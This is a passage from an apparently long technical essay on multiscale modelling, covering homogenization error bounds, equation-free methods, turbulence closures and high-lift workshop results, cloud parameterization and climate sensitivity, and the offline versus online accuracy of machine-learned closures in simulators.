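They trace the poor rate to the method, which treats one scale at a time and so ignores how neighbouring scales interact. Their alternative handles all the scales together and gives an effective coefficient that depends on the ratios between them. This greatly improves the error by replacing ε₂/ε₁ with e^(−cε₁/ε₂), where c is a positive constant. But the conductivity has to be analytic, a very strong form of smoothness that rules out sharp boundaries between materials, including those between our layers.

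Some gap is still necessary. Niu and colleagues combine two ripples with nearly equal periods, ε and ε/(1 + ε). Like two notes slightly out of tune, they produce a slow beat, and its wavelength is 1 however small ε is. The effective conductivity turns out to be

1 / (1 + α cos 2πx)

where α sets the strength of the ripples. With α = 0.4, this varies between 0.71 and 1.67 along the bar. No constant coefficient can reproduce that, although both ripples are as fine as we like.

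A material can even have infinitely many scales. Shen, Xu and Zhuge (2026) prove in *Quantitative Homogenization of Elliptic Equations with Infinitely Many Scales* that the largest ratio between neighbouring scales controls the error in this case, provided that the finer patterns weaken fast enough.

Armstrong, Bou-Rabee and Kuusi (2026), in *Superdiffusion and anomalous regularization in self-similar random incompressible flows*, study a particle that diffuses while being carried by a random flow that does not change over time. The flow has eddies of every size, so there is no gap between scales. It looks statistically the same at every magnification, apart from a change in strength. A number γ sets how much stronger the large eddies are than the small ones.

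A renormalization group argument absorbs the eddies, one size at a time, into an effective diffusivity. For small γ, an ordinary diffusion equation works at each scale r, but its diffusivity grows with r, eventually in proportion to r^γ. The particle's mean squared displacement grows as t^(2/(2−γ)), faster than in ordinary diffusion, where it grows as t. The main theorems have machine-checked proofs in the Lean proof assistant.

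In the ordinary homogenization described above, we can always reduce the error by looking at larger scales. Here the relative error is of order √γ |log γ|^(7/2) at every scale, because eddies of each new size add new randomness. Errors at widely separated scales are also nearly independent, so a good fit at one scale does not assure a good fit at another.

The guarantee is weak in practice, too. If the unknown constant is 1, γ has to be about 10⁻¹² before that expression falls to a tenth. Armstrong and colleagues expect the true error to be much smaller, close to √γ. They also note that setting γ to 4/3, the value for real turbulence, gives Richardson's law that the squared distance between two drifting particles grows as t³. But 4/3 is far outside the range the proof covers.

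### Filling in a coarse equation as it runs

Sometimes we know the form of the coarse equation but not its coefficients. For example, we may know that heat or momentum is conserved but have no formula for its flux. The *heterogeneous multiscale method*, which Weinan E and Björn Engquist introduced in 2003, gets the missing values by running small fine-scale simulations during the coarse run. Climate models that run a small cloud simulation inside each grid column work in a similar way.

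The coarse solver starts with a value at each point of a coarse grid. It computes the gradient between two neighbouring points and uses that gradient as the starting state for a fine simulation in a small box. After a short run, the solver averages the flux in the box and uses the result to advance the coarse solution.

With 100 coarse points along each side, the metre cube has a million boxes. If each box is ten pattern lengths wide, it contains a million fine grid points, so the boxes together contain 10¹², a thousandth of the full 10¹⁵. If the pattern is the same everywhere and the law is linear, one box is enough, and the modeller can compute the coefficient once in advance.

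The saving in computation depends on the gap between scales. Two alternative methods, the multiscale finite element method and localized orthogonal decomposition, don't need a gap. They solve small fine-scale problems around each coarse cell and construct the coarse solution from the results, but together those small problems have to cover the whole body.

*The WaveHoltz Heterogeneous Multiscale Method* (Rotem, Runborg and Appelö, 2026) applies the box method to steady vibrations in a finely structured material. In one test, the stiffness coefficient is 1.1 + sin(2πx/ε), for which the exact effective value is 0.458. A plain average of the flux in the box gives a relative error of 6.9%. A weighted average, with weights that fall smoothly to zero at the edges of the box and at the start and end of the run, reduces the error to 0.0013%. Both averages use the same fine simulation, so nearly all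 of the 6.9% error comes from the choice of average.

The total error in this method has three main parts. Replacing the real material with a uniform one adds an error of about ε. Using a finite box adds about (ε/η)^q, where η is the half-width of the box and q measures how smoothly the weights fade. The coarse grid adds about H²ω², where H is the grid spacing and ω is the driving frequency.

These errors can become large near *resonance*, where the driving frequency ω is a small distance δ from one of the body's natural frequencies. For a one-dimensional repeating material, Rotem and colleagues prove a bound in which ω/δ multiplies the relative error from both the box and the coarse grid. For the absolute error, the factor is 1/δ².

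A single mode of vibration shows why. Its response is proportional to 1/(ω² − ω₀²), where ω is the driving frequency, ω₀ is the natural frequency, and ω₀² is proportional to the effective stiffness. Suppose ω₀ is 100 and ω is 101.

| Error in the stiffness | ω² − ω₀² | Predicted response, relative to the true one |
|---|---|---|
| none | 201 | 1.00 |
| 1% too high | 101 | 1.99 |
| 1% too low | 301 | 0.67 |

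Near resonance, a 1% error in the coefficient can double the predicted vibration or reduce it by a third. Away from resonance, the same error would hardly matter. Converting an error bound for a coefficient into one for the system that uses it can therefore multiply the bound by a hundred or more.

Rotem and colleagues also compared their method with full fine-scale solutions. At ω = 10, the relative difference was 6.0% for ε = 0.01 and 1.0% for ε = 0.001. At ω = 20, it was 10.8% for ε = 0.01 and 3.1% for ε = 0.001. Across a range of frequencies, the error spiked near the natural frequencies, as the theory predicts.

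### Computing without a coarse equation

*Equation-free* methods go a step further. Yannis Kevrekidis and colleagues developed them in the early 2000s for systems where modellers know which coarse variables they care about, but can't write down even the form of the coarse law. Each cycle has four steps:

1. *Lifting*: build a full fine state that matches the current coarse values.
2. *Simulation*: run the fine model for a short time.
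3. *Restriction*: read the coarse values off the result.
4. *Extrapolation*: estimate their rate of change and leap ahead.

We can try this on the two metal blocks from earlier, where x is the temperature of the block with the thermometer, y is the temperature of the hidden block, and d determines how fast the hidden block settles. We assume that we can simulate both blocks but have no equation for x alone. To lift x = 1, we need a value for y, and since we have no information about it, we choose 0. We then run the simulation for 0.3 time units and measure the rate at which x is decaying.

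| d | Rate just after lifting | Rate after 0.3 | True long-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.897 | 0.890 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.747 | 0.382 |

With d = 10, the hidden block quickly recovers from our bad guess, which is known as *healing*, and the estimate is within 1% of the true rate. With d = 2, the estimate is still almost twice the true rate. Waiting longer helps, but getting within 1% takes about 2.4 time units. By then x has already lost 71% of its starting value, so little of its decay is left to skip.

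The savings can be large when healing is much faster than the change in the coarse variables. Suppose the fine model is molecular dynamics, healing takes one picosecond, and the coarse variables change over ten nanoseconds. We simulate two picoseconds, using the second one to measure the slope, and then leap 100 picoseconds. Each cycle covers 102 picoseconds but simulates only two, so the work falls by a factor of 51. If the coarse variables decay exponentially, the leaps introduce an error of about 0.5% over the ten nanoseconds.

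We can leave gaps in space as well. If we simulate only small patches, each a tenth as wide as the distance between their centres, they fill a thousandth of the volume. We interpolate between the patches to get the conditions at their edges. Together, the two savings reduce the computation by a factor of 51,000.

Molecular simulations are noisy. If we estimate the slope from two readings one picosecond apart, leaping 100 picoseconds multiplies the random error in each reading by about 140. Averaging over about 20,000 independent copies brings the error back down, but uses up nearly all of the 51,000-fold saving. The copies can run in parallel, so the wait is still 51 times shorter.

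The total error therefore includes the error left from the bad guess after healing, the amplified noise, and the errors from the leap and from interpolating between patches. Any mistake in the fine model adds further error.

All of this assumes that the coarse variables are the right ones, and a bad choice is especially harmful here. Suppose we describe the steel beam only by its shape and temperature. Each lifting step then has to invent an arrangement of dislocations, and a modeller who doesn't track past bending will probably use that of fresh steel. When the simulated beam bends a little, the fine run creates new dislocations, but the next lifting step discards them. The steel therefore never hardens, however long the calculation runs, even though the fine model includes the physics of hardening.

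Averages can be the wrong variables even in very simple systems. Imagine bugs that wander at random, die at random and give birth right beside themselves. They form clusters even if births and deaths balance and the average density stays uniform. A lifting step that knows only the density scatters the bugs evenly and destroys the clusters each time. The remedy is to add a variable that measures how closely the bugs are bunched, just as tracking y would cure the two blocks. (The alternative is to give the coarse law a memory, but a cycle that restarts the fine state each time has nowhere to keep one.)

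A modeller can check for a missing variable by lifting the same coarse state in several different ways, running each version past the healing time, and comparing the coarse results. If the results disagree, the coarse variables don't determine what happens next, but agreement covers only the versions the modeller thought to try. For example, ten lifts of the beam with random arrangements of fresh steel will agree closely even if the steel's past use affects how the beam behaves.

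## Standing in for unresolved turbulence and clouds

Homogenization works best when the fine structure is much smaller than the body that contains it. Turbulent fluids don't meet this condition. The air flowing over a wing contains eddies of every size, from the thickness of the layer of slowed air along the wing's surface down to a few hundredths of a millimetre. Climate modellers have the same problem with clouds. In both fields the coarse equations need closures fitted partly to experiments, and these closures cause much of the error in the predictions.

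### Why the averaged equations never close

The Navier-Stokes equations are Newton's second law for a fluid. If the density ρ is constant, they read

∂uᵢ/∂t + ∂(uᵢuⱼ)/∂xⱼ = −(1/ρ) ∂p/∂xᵢ + ν ∇²uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the velocity in direction i, p is the pressure and ν is the viscosity. A repeated index, such as j, is summed over the three directions.

Now write the velocity as a mean plus a fluctuation, u = U + u′, and average the whole equation. The linear terms keep their form, with U in place of u. The product uᵢuⱼ does not. Suppose the wind at some point blows at 8 metres per second half the time and at 12 the other half. The mean is 10, and its square is 100, but the mean of the squares is 104. The averaged equation needs an extra term for the missing 4:

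∂Uᵢ/∂t + ∂(UᵢUⱼ)/∂xⱼ = −(1/ρ) ∂P/∂xᵢ + ν ∇²Uᵢ − ∂⟨uᵢ′uⱼ′⟩/∂xⱼ

The angle brackets stand for an average. The six new unknowns ⟨uᵢ′uⱼ′⟩ are the *Reynolds stresses*, named after Osborne Reynolds, who derived them in 1895. They represent momentum carried by eddies. Near a wall, eddies carry faster fluid towards the wall and slower fluid away from it, so the drag on the wall is much greater than viscosity alone would cause.

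We can derive an equation for the Reynolds stresses too, by multiplying the equation for one fluctuation by another fluctuation and averaging. But it contains triple products, ⟨uᵢ′uⱼ′uₖ′⟩, which add ten more unknowns, and the equation for those contains products of four. The toy law du/dt = −u² has the same problem:

d⟨u⟩/dt = −⟨u²⟩

d⟨u²⟩/dt = −2⟨u³⟩

d⟨u³⟩/dt = −3⟨u⁴⟩

Each equation contains an unknown that only the next equation can supply, so the modeller eventually has to stop and put in a closure. Most engineers stop at the first level, the Reynolds-averaged Navier-Stokes (RANS) equations.

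### Eddies as extra viscosity

Joseph Boussinesq suggested in 1877 that eddies mix momentum the way molecules do, only more strongly. For flow along a wall, his assumption is

−⟨u′v′⟩ = νₜ dU/dy

where u′ is the fluctuation along the wall, v′ is the fluctuation away from it, and y is the distance from the wall. The coefficient νₜ is the *eddy viscosity*. It isn't a property of the fluid, as *Exactly Divergence-free Hybrid Discontinuous Galerkin Method for Incompressible Turbulent Flows* (2020) points out, and it varies from place to place within one flow.

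The widely used k-epsilon model calculates νₜ from two quantities. One is k, the kinetic energy of the fluctuations per kilogram, and the other is ε, the rate at which viscosity turns that energy into heat:

νₜ = 0.09 k²/ε

The formula takes this form because k²/ε is the only product of powers of k and ε with the units of viscosity. The constant comes from experiments. In a simple shear layer, −⟨u′v′⟩ is close to 0.3k, the value given in *Direct numerical simulation of two boundary layers with the same pressure distribution* (2024). If turbulence there gains energy from the mean flow as fast as it loses energy to heat, then −⟨u′v′⟩ dU/dy = ε. Using this to eliminate dU/dy from Boussinesq's formula gives νₜ = ⟨u′v′⟩²/ε, which is about 0.09k²/ε.

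Two more equations describe how k and ε change as the flow carries them along. The one for ε is mostly guesswork guided by units:

rate of change of ε = 1.44 (ε/k) P − 1.92 ε²/k + diffusion

P is the rate at which the mean flow feeds energy to the turbulence. The constant 1.92 controls how fast turbulence dies out behind a grid of bars in a wind tunnel. With this value, k falls as t^(−1.09), while experiments mostly give an exponent nearer −1.2 or −1.3. Modellers accept the mismatch because the constants are a compromise between several kinds of flow.

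The model performs better than one would expect from such a crude description. *Direct numerical simulation of two boundary layers with the same pressure distribution* compared several RANS models with fully resolved flow over curved walls and found that the models captured a wide variety of features of the real turbulence with at most two quantities.

But the analogy with molecules is weak because, as *Average turbulence dynamics from a one-parameter kinetic theory* (2024) argues, the eddies and the mean flow are not separated in scale. A molecule in air travels less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre between collisions, so its effect depends on the local velocity gradient. A large eddy can cross much of the layer of slowed air and bring momentum from places where the gradient was quite different.

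In a simple shear flow, the formula also wrongly makes the mean square of the fluctuations 2k/3 in all three directions. Near a wall, the real values are roughly 1.0k along the flow, 0.6k across it and 0.4k away from the wall. This error hardly matters on a flat plate, where only the shear stress affects the mean flow, but it does matter in the corner between a wing and a fuselage. Rumsey (2024), in *High-Lift Prediction Workshops*, explains that the differences there drive a swirling motion that helps keep the flow attached, and that a linear eddy viscosity can't produce this motion.

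Strong curvature and swirl also cause errors. A convex surface damps turbulence and a concave one strengthens it, but the basic formula has no term for either effect. In the core of a vortex, RANS models often produce too much eddy viscosity, so the simulated vortex fades too soon. Corrections exist for corners, curvature and vortices, and some of them work well.

Separation has been much harder to fix. It occurs when the air near a surface slows, reverses and lifts away, as when a wing stalls. For flow over hills, *Deep Structured Neural Networks for Turbulence Closure Modelling* (2022) calculated the best possible eddy viscosity from the known stresses. Even this value left large errors in every component of the stress where the flow separated. A better formula for νₜ therefore can't solve the problem on its own, because the assumption that stress is proportional to the local velocity gradient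 is wrong where the flow separates.

### What it would take to resolve everything

The alternative is to simulate every eddy. The amount of computation required depends on the Reynolds number, Re = UL/ν, where U is a typical speed, L is a typical length and ν is the fluid's kinematic viscosity. Air moving at 15 metres per second past an object one metre long has a Reynolds number of about a million.

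The largest eddies pass energy to smaller ones at a rate of about U³/L. Viscosity halts this cascade at a size of

η = (ν³/ε)^(1/4) ≈ L / Re^(3/4)

The grid needs about Re^(3/4) points in each direction, or Re^(9/4) in total. At Re = 10⁶, that is about 3 × 10¹³ points. The number of time steps also grows with Re, so the total work grows roughly as Re³.

*Large-eddy simulation*, or LES, is a compromise. It averages over a region about the size of a grid cell instead of over time, so the large eddies stay in the simulation and only the small ones need a closure. Joseph Smagorinsky, a meteorologist, proposed the classic one in 1963:

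νₜ = (C Δ)² |S|

Δ is the width of a grid cell and |S| is the size of the local velocity gradients, excluding pure rotation. Theory for turbulence far from walls gives C ≈ 0.17, but simulations of channel flow work better with about 0.1. Because the formula squares C, the two values give eddy viscosities that differ by nearly a factor of three.

Massimo Germano and colleagues found a way in 1991 to estimate C during the run. Their *dynamic procedure* blurs the simulated flow a second time, over a width of 2Δ. The simulation already contains the eddies between Δ and 2Δ, so the program can compute their stress directly. Smagorinsky's formula, applied at both widths, predicts the same stress up to the unknown factor C²:

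computed stress = C² × (prediction with C = 1)

The program picks the C² that fits best. This assumes that C is the same at both widths, which is reasonable if eddies just above and just below the grid size behave alike, though they may not do so close to a wall.

Smagorinsky's formula can only take energy out of the resolved flow. Energy does move from large eddies to small ones on average, but some also passes back. When researchers blur fully resolved simulations, they find this *backscatter* at a large share of points, around half with some filters. The dynamic procedure can reproduce it by giving a negative C², but a negative viscosity makes small ripples grow exponentially and can make the calculation fail. Most programs therefore average C² over a region or replace negative values with zero. Others add random forces, much as protein modellers add a random force to the friction in the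 generalized Langevin equation.

### The problem at the wall

Eddies near a wall are about as large as their distance from it, so there is no gap in size between large and small eddies at the surface. On a wing one metre from front to back, in air moving at 75 metres per second, the layer of slowed air is about 18 millimetres thick at the rear. The innermost part of this layer, where viscosity acts directly on the mean flow, is about 0.16 millimetres thick. Yang and Griffin (2020) estimate in *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation* that this innermost part takes about two-thirds of the grid points in a large-eddy simulation (LES) that resolves the flow down to the wall.

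A *wall-modelled* LES does not resolve the thin layer of flow next to the surface. It calculates the friction from the velocity a short distance away, using a formula, usually one in which the mean velocity grows with the logarithm of distance from the surface. Hybrid methods use RANS near the wall and LES farther out. Both approaches still rely on a fitted closure in the region where separation begins.

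The saving is enormous. These are the numbers of grid points that Yang and Griffin's formulas give for a flat plate four times as long as it is wide, with Re based on its length:

| Re | Everything resolved | LES resolved to the wall | Wall-modelled LES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁷ | 9 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁷ |
| 10⁸ | 1 × 10¹² | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁸ |
| 10⁹ | 1 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹² | 3 × 10⁹ |

The values in the first column grow slightly more slowly than Re^(9/4) because only the region near the plate needs the finest grid. If we count time steps as well, making Re ten times larger multiplies the work by about 800 for full resolution, 500 for LES resolved to the wall and 14 for LES with a wall model.

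### A landing aircraft as a test

An airliner coming in to land extends slats at the front of its wings and flaps at the back. The greatest lift it can produce this way limits how slowly it can fly. Since 2010, the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics has held workshops in which groups from many countries simulate the same aircraft model and compare their results with wind-tunnel data. For the fourth workshop, in 2022, 44 groups submitted 184 sets of results.

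The fifth took place in August 2024. The High Lift Prediction Workshop's *Committee Summary* (2024) gives the scatter in the lift coefficient, defined as 2√3 standard deviations. (If the results were spread evenly over an interval, this would be its full width.)

| Angle and configuration | RANS | Hybrid RANS/LES | Wall-modelled LES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low angle, slats only | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
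| Low angle, slats and flaps | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Low angle, full landing configuration | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Near maximum lift, slats only | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Near maximum lift, slats and flaps | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Near maximum lift, full landing configuration | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

An aircraft like this in landing configuration has a maximum lift coefficient of roughly 2.5, so a scatter of 0.47 is nearly a fifth of that value. The LES-based methods are far more consistent at maximum lift, while RANS is more consistent at low angles of attack with the flaps out.

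Scatter measures only how much simulations disagree, so the flow patterns are better evidence of which method is right, and near stall they favour LES. Every RANS submission showed false separation behind the brackets that hold the slats, while the LES-based methods gave more realistic patterns. Rumsey reports from the earlier workshops that when RANS got a reasonable maximum lift, it was usually "for the wrong reasons". It predicted too much separation on the outer wing and too little near the fuselage, and the two errors partly cancelled in the total lift.

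LES can also be accurate by coincidence. *Wall-modeled large-eddy simulation based on building-block flows* (2022) reports an accurate force prediction for the same type of aircraft that resulted from errors cancelling when the program added up the forces over the surface. An engineer who checked only the total lift would have accepted both models.

Agreement between programs can mislead too. One case at the fifth workshop was a wing and body without slats or flaps. Properly converged RANS programs with the same turbulence model gave lift coefficients between 1.076 and 1.080. Wall-modelled LES results clustered around two values, 1.02 and 1.08. There was no experiment for this case, and other turbulence models gave different answers. The close agreement shows that the RANS programs solve the same equations correctly, but it gives little evidence about whether the equations are right.

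Near stall, even one set of equations can have more than one solution. *RANS Prediction of Aerodynamic Characteristics of CRM-HL Configuration Using OpenFOAM* (2025) found two separation patterns at the same angle of attack, a form of hysteresis. Which pattern a program computes can depend on the flow it starts from, so there may be no single RANS prediction whose error we could bound.

NASA aims to predict maximum lift to within 5%. Specialists at a May 2025 meeting agreed that wall-modelled LES had made significant progress towards this goal, according to Coleman, Malik and colleagues (2025) in *The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications*. But nobody had yet shown predictive ability on a realistic aircraft shape that researchers had not already used for validation. The workshop groups had also shared results for a year beforehand, so their entries were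 not truly blind. Coleman and colleagues add that wall-modelled LES is often less accurate than RANS at low angles of attack and still needs an expert to set up the grid.

Differences between runs look more trustworthy than absolute values. At the 2024 workshop, most participants' results changed with Reynolds number much as preliminary measurements did, although the lift values were widely scattered.

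### A cloud in half a grid cell

A climate model has all the difficulties of modeling turbulence, and must also account for condensation. Suppose half of a grid cell has a relative humidity of 70% and the other half 110%. The moist half forms a cloud, but a model that uses only the mean humidity of 90% predicts none.

The usual remedy is to assume a distribution of humidity within the cell. The choice of shape is a closure, and it matters. The three distributions below all have a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

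| Assumed distribution of humidity | Share of the cell above 100% |
|---|---|
| Two equal halves | 50% |
| Even spread | 36% |
| Bell curve | 31% |

Averaging over a grid cell also causes an error in reflected sunlight. In a common approximation, a cloud reflects a fraction τ/(τ + 7.7) of the light that hits it, where τ is its optical thickness. A uniform cloud with τ = 10 that fills the cell reflects 56%. If the same water is in only half the cell, τ is 20 there and zero elsewhere, and the cell reflects only 36%. A model that spreads the water evenly has to count only about 43% of it to get the right reflection.

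Some models do this. The German model ICON, as used in *nextGEMS* (Segura, Pedruzo-Bagazgoitia and colleagues, 2025), has no scheme for partly cloudy cells. Instead, it multiplies the liquid water in clouds by a factor between 0.4 and 0.8 before calculating the reflected sunlight. The factor depends on how stable the lower atmosphere is, because stable air tends to have more uniform cloud sheets.

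### Storms smaller than the grid

The rising core of a thunderstorm is at most a few kilometres wide, while a cell in a conventional climate model is around 100 kilometres wide. Most such models use a *mass-flux scheme*, which replaces all the updraughts in a cell with an average plume. The upward transport of a quantity q, such as water vapour, is

flux = M (q in the updraught − q in the cell), with M = ρ a w

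where ρ is the air density, a is the fraction of the cell that updraughts cover and w is their speed. If updraughts cover 1% of a cell and rise at 5 metres per second, M is about 0.05 kilograms per square metre per second. If each kilogram of their air holds 3 extra grams of vapour, they carry up the equivalent of 13 millimetres of rain a day.

M increases with height where the plume draws in surrounding air and decreases where air leaves it. The modeller sets both rates, and the results are very sensitive to the rate at which air is drawn in, because dry air mixing into a plume can stop it from rising.

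Two more rules complete the scheme. The *trigger* determines when convection starts. Typically, the program lifts an imaginary parcel of air from near the ground and checks whether it becomes lighter than its surroundings. The scheme's own *closure* sets M at the base of the cloud. A common version calculates how much energy rising parcels could release and sets M so that convection would use up that energy in about an hour.

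The scheme assumes that a grid cell holds many storms, which cover little of it and adjust faster than the large-scale weather changes. These assumptions fail when cells are between about 1 and 10 kilometres wide, because one updraught can fill a cell. But the grid is still too coarse to simulate the storm properly, which requires several cells across each updraught. Modellers who keep the scheme may count part of a storm twice, but if they switch it off, simulated storms can't be narrower than a few cells, however narrow the real ones are.

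### How clouds spread the warming estimates

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the long-run global warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In the latest completed round of international model comparisons, CMIP6, it ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 °C across 27 models, with ten above 4.5 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also used the temperature record, past climates and studies of individual processes. Its 2021 assessment gave a best estimate of 3 °C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. The value is still disputed. In 2023, James Hansen and colleagues estimated 4.8 ± 1.2 °C, mainly from the warming at the end of the last ice age.

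Cloud feedback is the largest source of uncertainty in climate sensitivity, according to Hill, Finney and Zelinka (2025), in *Cloud Feedback Uncertainty in the Equatorial Pacific Across CMIP6 Models*. Simple arithmetic shows why it has so much leverage. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 3.9 watts per square metre. Suppose that, clouds aside, each degree of warming lets an extra 1.6 watts per square metre escape to space, and that changes in clouds hold back c of those watts. Then

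warming = 3.9 / (1.6 − c)

For c = 0, 0.4 and 0.8, the warming is 2.4, 3.3 and 4.9 °C. Raising c from 0.4 to 0.8 adds almost twice as much warming as raising it from 0 to 0.4 because, as with vibrations near resonance, the result depends on a small difference between larger numbers. Clouds reflect roughly 45 to 50 watts of sunlight per square metre. Since 0.4 watts is less than 1% of that, the closures would have to predict the change in clouds to within a fraction of a percent per degree of warming.

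Observations of how present-day clouds respond to temperature now show that clouds are very unlikely to reduce the warming overall, but they leave a wide range for how much clouds could amplify it.

### Tuning and errors that cancel

Modellers adjust uncertain cloud parameters until the simulated planet absorbs and emits about the right amount of energy. Without this step, the simulated climate would drift. But many combinations of errors give the same total energy.

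A model's errors can cancel in today's climate but not in a warmer one. Suppose real clouds cover 50% of a region and reflect 40% of the sunlight that hits them, while a model's clouds cover 40% and reflect 50%. Both reflect 20% of the region's sunlight, so the model passes the test. If warming then removes one percentage point of cloud cover from each, the share of sunlight reflected falls by 0.4 percentage points in the real region and 0.5 in the model, so the model overstates the feedback by a quarter.

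Segura and colleagues give an unusually open account of this process for two models, ICON and IFS-FESOM. Their changes to IFS-FESOM, which comes from European weather forecasting, included slowing the erosion of cloud edges, reducing the minimum size of ice particles and changing an interpolation method. Together, the changes raised reflected sunlight by about 5 watts per square metre and cut outgoing heat by about 3, each comparable to the effect of doubling carbon dioxide.

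The simulation produced a global mean temperature of 14.94 °C for 2020 to 2023, compared with 14.91 °C in observations. But its cloud sheets off California reflected too little sunlight in summer, when they matter most. The clouds there held too little water or sat too far from the coast. Since the global mean was still close to observations, errors elsewhere must have offset this one.

Programming mistakes can also go unnoticed among the other errors. ICON's first run with 5-kilometre cells lost energy at about 4 watts per square metre, and the surface cooled by about 2 °C. IFS-FESOM had a leak in its water budget that produced 4.6% too much precipitation. Segura and colleagues note that the bugs behind these leaks were already present in coarser versions but caused no evident problem there. Correcting the heat capacity used at the surface in ICON cut the energy passing from the surface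 to the atmosphere by about 29%.

### What finer grids have fixed

Kilometre-scale models simulate large storms directly. Segura and colleagues ran both of their models for 30 simulated years with atmospheric cells about 10 kilometres wide. The runs took about 26 and 18 days of computing, at 414 and 600 simulated days per day, and laid the groundwork for the climate simulations of the European Union's Destination Earth programme. Finer grids need much more computing power. The American model SCREAM reached about 420 simulated days per day with 3.3-kilometre cells, but needed 8,192 nodes of the supercomputer Frontier, according to *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026).

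Some old problems have improved. ICON has no convection scheme, but it puts the tropical rain belt in roughly the right place over land and over the eastern Pacific. It also reproduces the yearly cycle of reflected sunlight off California well. But in the western Pacific it produces 7 millimetres a day too little rain at the equator and splits the rain belt in two, a familiar fault of conventional models. IFS-FESOM, which keeps a convection scheme, is 3 millimetres a day short. Segura and colleagues expect to improve ICON's rain there by further tuning how it represents turbulence and the formation of cloud droplets and ice.

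Much of the turbulence and cloud is still too small for the grid to resolve. A cell 3 kilometres wide and 200 metres high contains about 10¹⁸ millimetre-sized turbulent motions (DeWitt 2026, *Weather and Climate Without Fluid Mechanics*). Resolving low cloud sheets requires cells of roughly 100 metres or less. In ICON, going from 10-kilometre to 5-kilometre cells made the model about seven times slower on the same number of nodes. If every halving slowed the model by the same factor, going from 10 kilometres to 100 metres would take about 400,000 times as much computing, even without extra vertical levels.

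Embedded cloud simulations avoid a convection scheme with less computation. Each column of a conventional climate model contains its own small storm simulation, usually a vertical slice with cells 1 to 4 kilometres wide. Models built this way better reproduce the time of day when rain falls and the large groups of storms that travel around the tropics over a month or two. But the cells are still too coarse for low clouds, and an individual storm can't move from one column's slice into the next.

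It isn't yet clear that resolving storms narrows the range of climate sensitivity. Schmidt, Toda and colleagues (2026), in *More positive climate feedback with higher resolution*, ran ICON with cells of 20, 10 and 5 kilometres and warmed the sea surface by 4 °C in each case. The damping of the warming weakened as the cells got smaller, and the change between 20 and 5 kilometres was about as large as the whole spread among CMIP6 models.

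*ICON Simulations Suggest Model-Dependent Cloud Feedbacks in Global Storm-Resolving Models* compares two resolutions of the same model and describes the model's feedbacks as remarkably consistent. Both findings could be true if most of the change happens between 20 and 10 kilometres. That would fit Schmidt and colleagues' result that ICON falls within the CMIP6 range at 10 and 5 kilometres.

At 5 kilometres, ICON's total feedback is also very close to that of X-SHiELD, an independent American model with 3.4-kilometre cells. But Schmidt and colleagues found that the contributions from reflected sunlight and outgoing heat differ significantly between the two models, so at least one model must have errors that cancel.

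## Machine-learned components inside physical simulators

A climate modeller can run a finer model that simulates rising plumes, record what they do, and fit a neural network to the records, instead of choosing by hand how fast a plume draws in dry air. Researchers now use neural networks in three roles.

| Role | Training data | Where the output enters |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate for a whole solver | inputs paired with finished solutions | it is the answer, or the starting state for the next step |
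| Closure inside a solver | averaged records of a finer simulation, or observations | the rates of change in each grid cell, at every time step |
| Force field | energies and forces from quantum calculations | Newton's laws, at every time step |

A *surrogate* is a cheap model fitted to imitate the outputs of an expensive one. Many surrogates are *neural operators*, networks that turn one whole function into another, such as a heat source into the temperature it produces. Each layer of a common type, the Fourier neural operator, computes

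new z(x) = σ( W z(x) + b + ∫ κ(x − y) z(y) dy )

Here z is a list of values at each point, W and b mix the values at a single point, κ gathers information from the whole domain, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Training determines W, b and κ. None of them depends on a grid, so the same network can run at several resolutions.

A learned closure keeps the existing solver and supplies only the effect of the processes that the solver does not resolve. A learned force field computes the forces on atoms from their positions, replacing the density functional theory calculation that would otherwise be needed at every step.

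### Offline and online accuracy

*Offline* accuracy is how well a network's outputs match stored data held out of training. *Online* accuracy is how well the whole simulation performs with the network running inside it. In an offline test, a mistake on one example does not affect the next because every input comes from the reference simulation, whereas in an online test each output changes the simulation state that the network receives as its next input.

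One consequence is that small errors accumulate. Suppose the network adds an error δ at each step, and each step also multiplies the existing error by g. After n steps the error is

δ (gⁿ − 1) / (g − 1)

If a network adds an error of δ = 0.001 at each step of a simulation, and each step multiplies the existing error by g, then after 1,000 steps the error is 0.1 for g = 0.99, 1 for g = 1, and about 2,100 for g = 1.01. An offline score measures δ but not g, which depends partly on how the network responds to errors it has already caused.

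The simulation can also drift into states that the training data don't contain. Suppose a physical process keeps a quantity x equal to another quantity y, so that x = y in every stored record. Consider two candidate rules:

x′ = −(x − y)

x′ = +(x − y)

Both rules give zero on every record, so both have perfect offline scores. Online, with y held fixed, a deviation of 0.001 decays under the first rule but grows to 1 in about seven time units under the second. The atmosphere has many balances of this kind, such as the one between wind and pressure. Records of a healthy simulation contain few large departures from these balances, so training does little to determine how the network responds to them.

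### Learned clouds in a climate model

In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) replaced the part of the climate model ICON that computes how cloud droplets, ice, rain and snow form and change. They took 12 days of January output from a run with 5-kilometre cells, averaged the results over 80-kilometre cells, and trained a network to predict the rates of change of temperature and six forms of water. They then put the network into a version of ICON with 80-kilometre cells.

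R² in this table is the share of the variation in the test data that the network accounts for.

| Training samples | Network parameters | Offline R² | Time before instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 340,000 | 0.674 | 5 days |
| 20 million | 6,700 | 0.681 | 2 months |
| 1 million | 340,000 | 0.694 | 4 months |
| 20 million | 87,500 | 0.713 | 2 years |
| 5 million | 340,000 | 0.722 | 1.3 years |
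| 10 million | 340,000 | 0.733 | 6 years |
| 20 million | 340,000 | 0.742 | at least 10 years |

Sarauer and colleagues conclude that offline skill is not a good measure of stability. That seems slightly too harsh, since a higher score nearly always goes with a longer run in their results. But the scores don't indicate how much longer a run will last. Of two networks that scored 0.67 and 0.74, one lasted five days and the other ten years.

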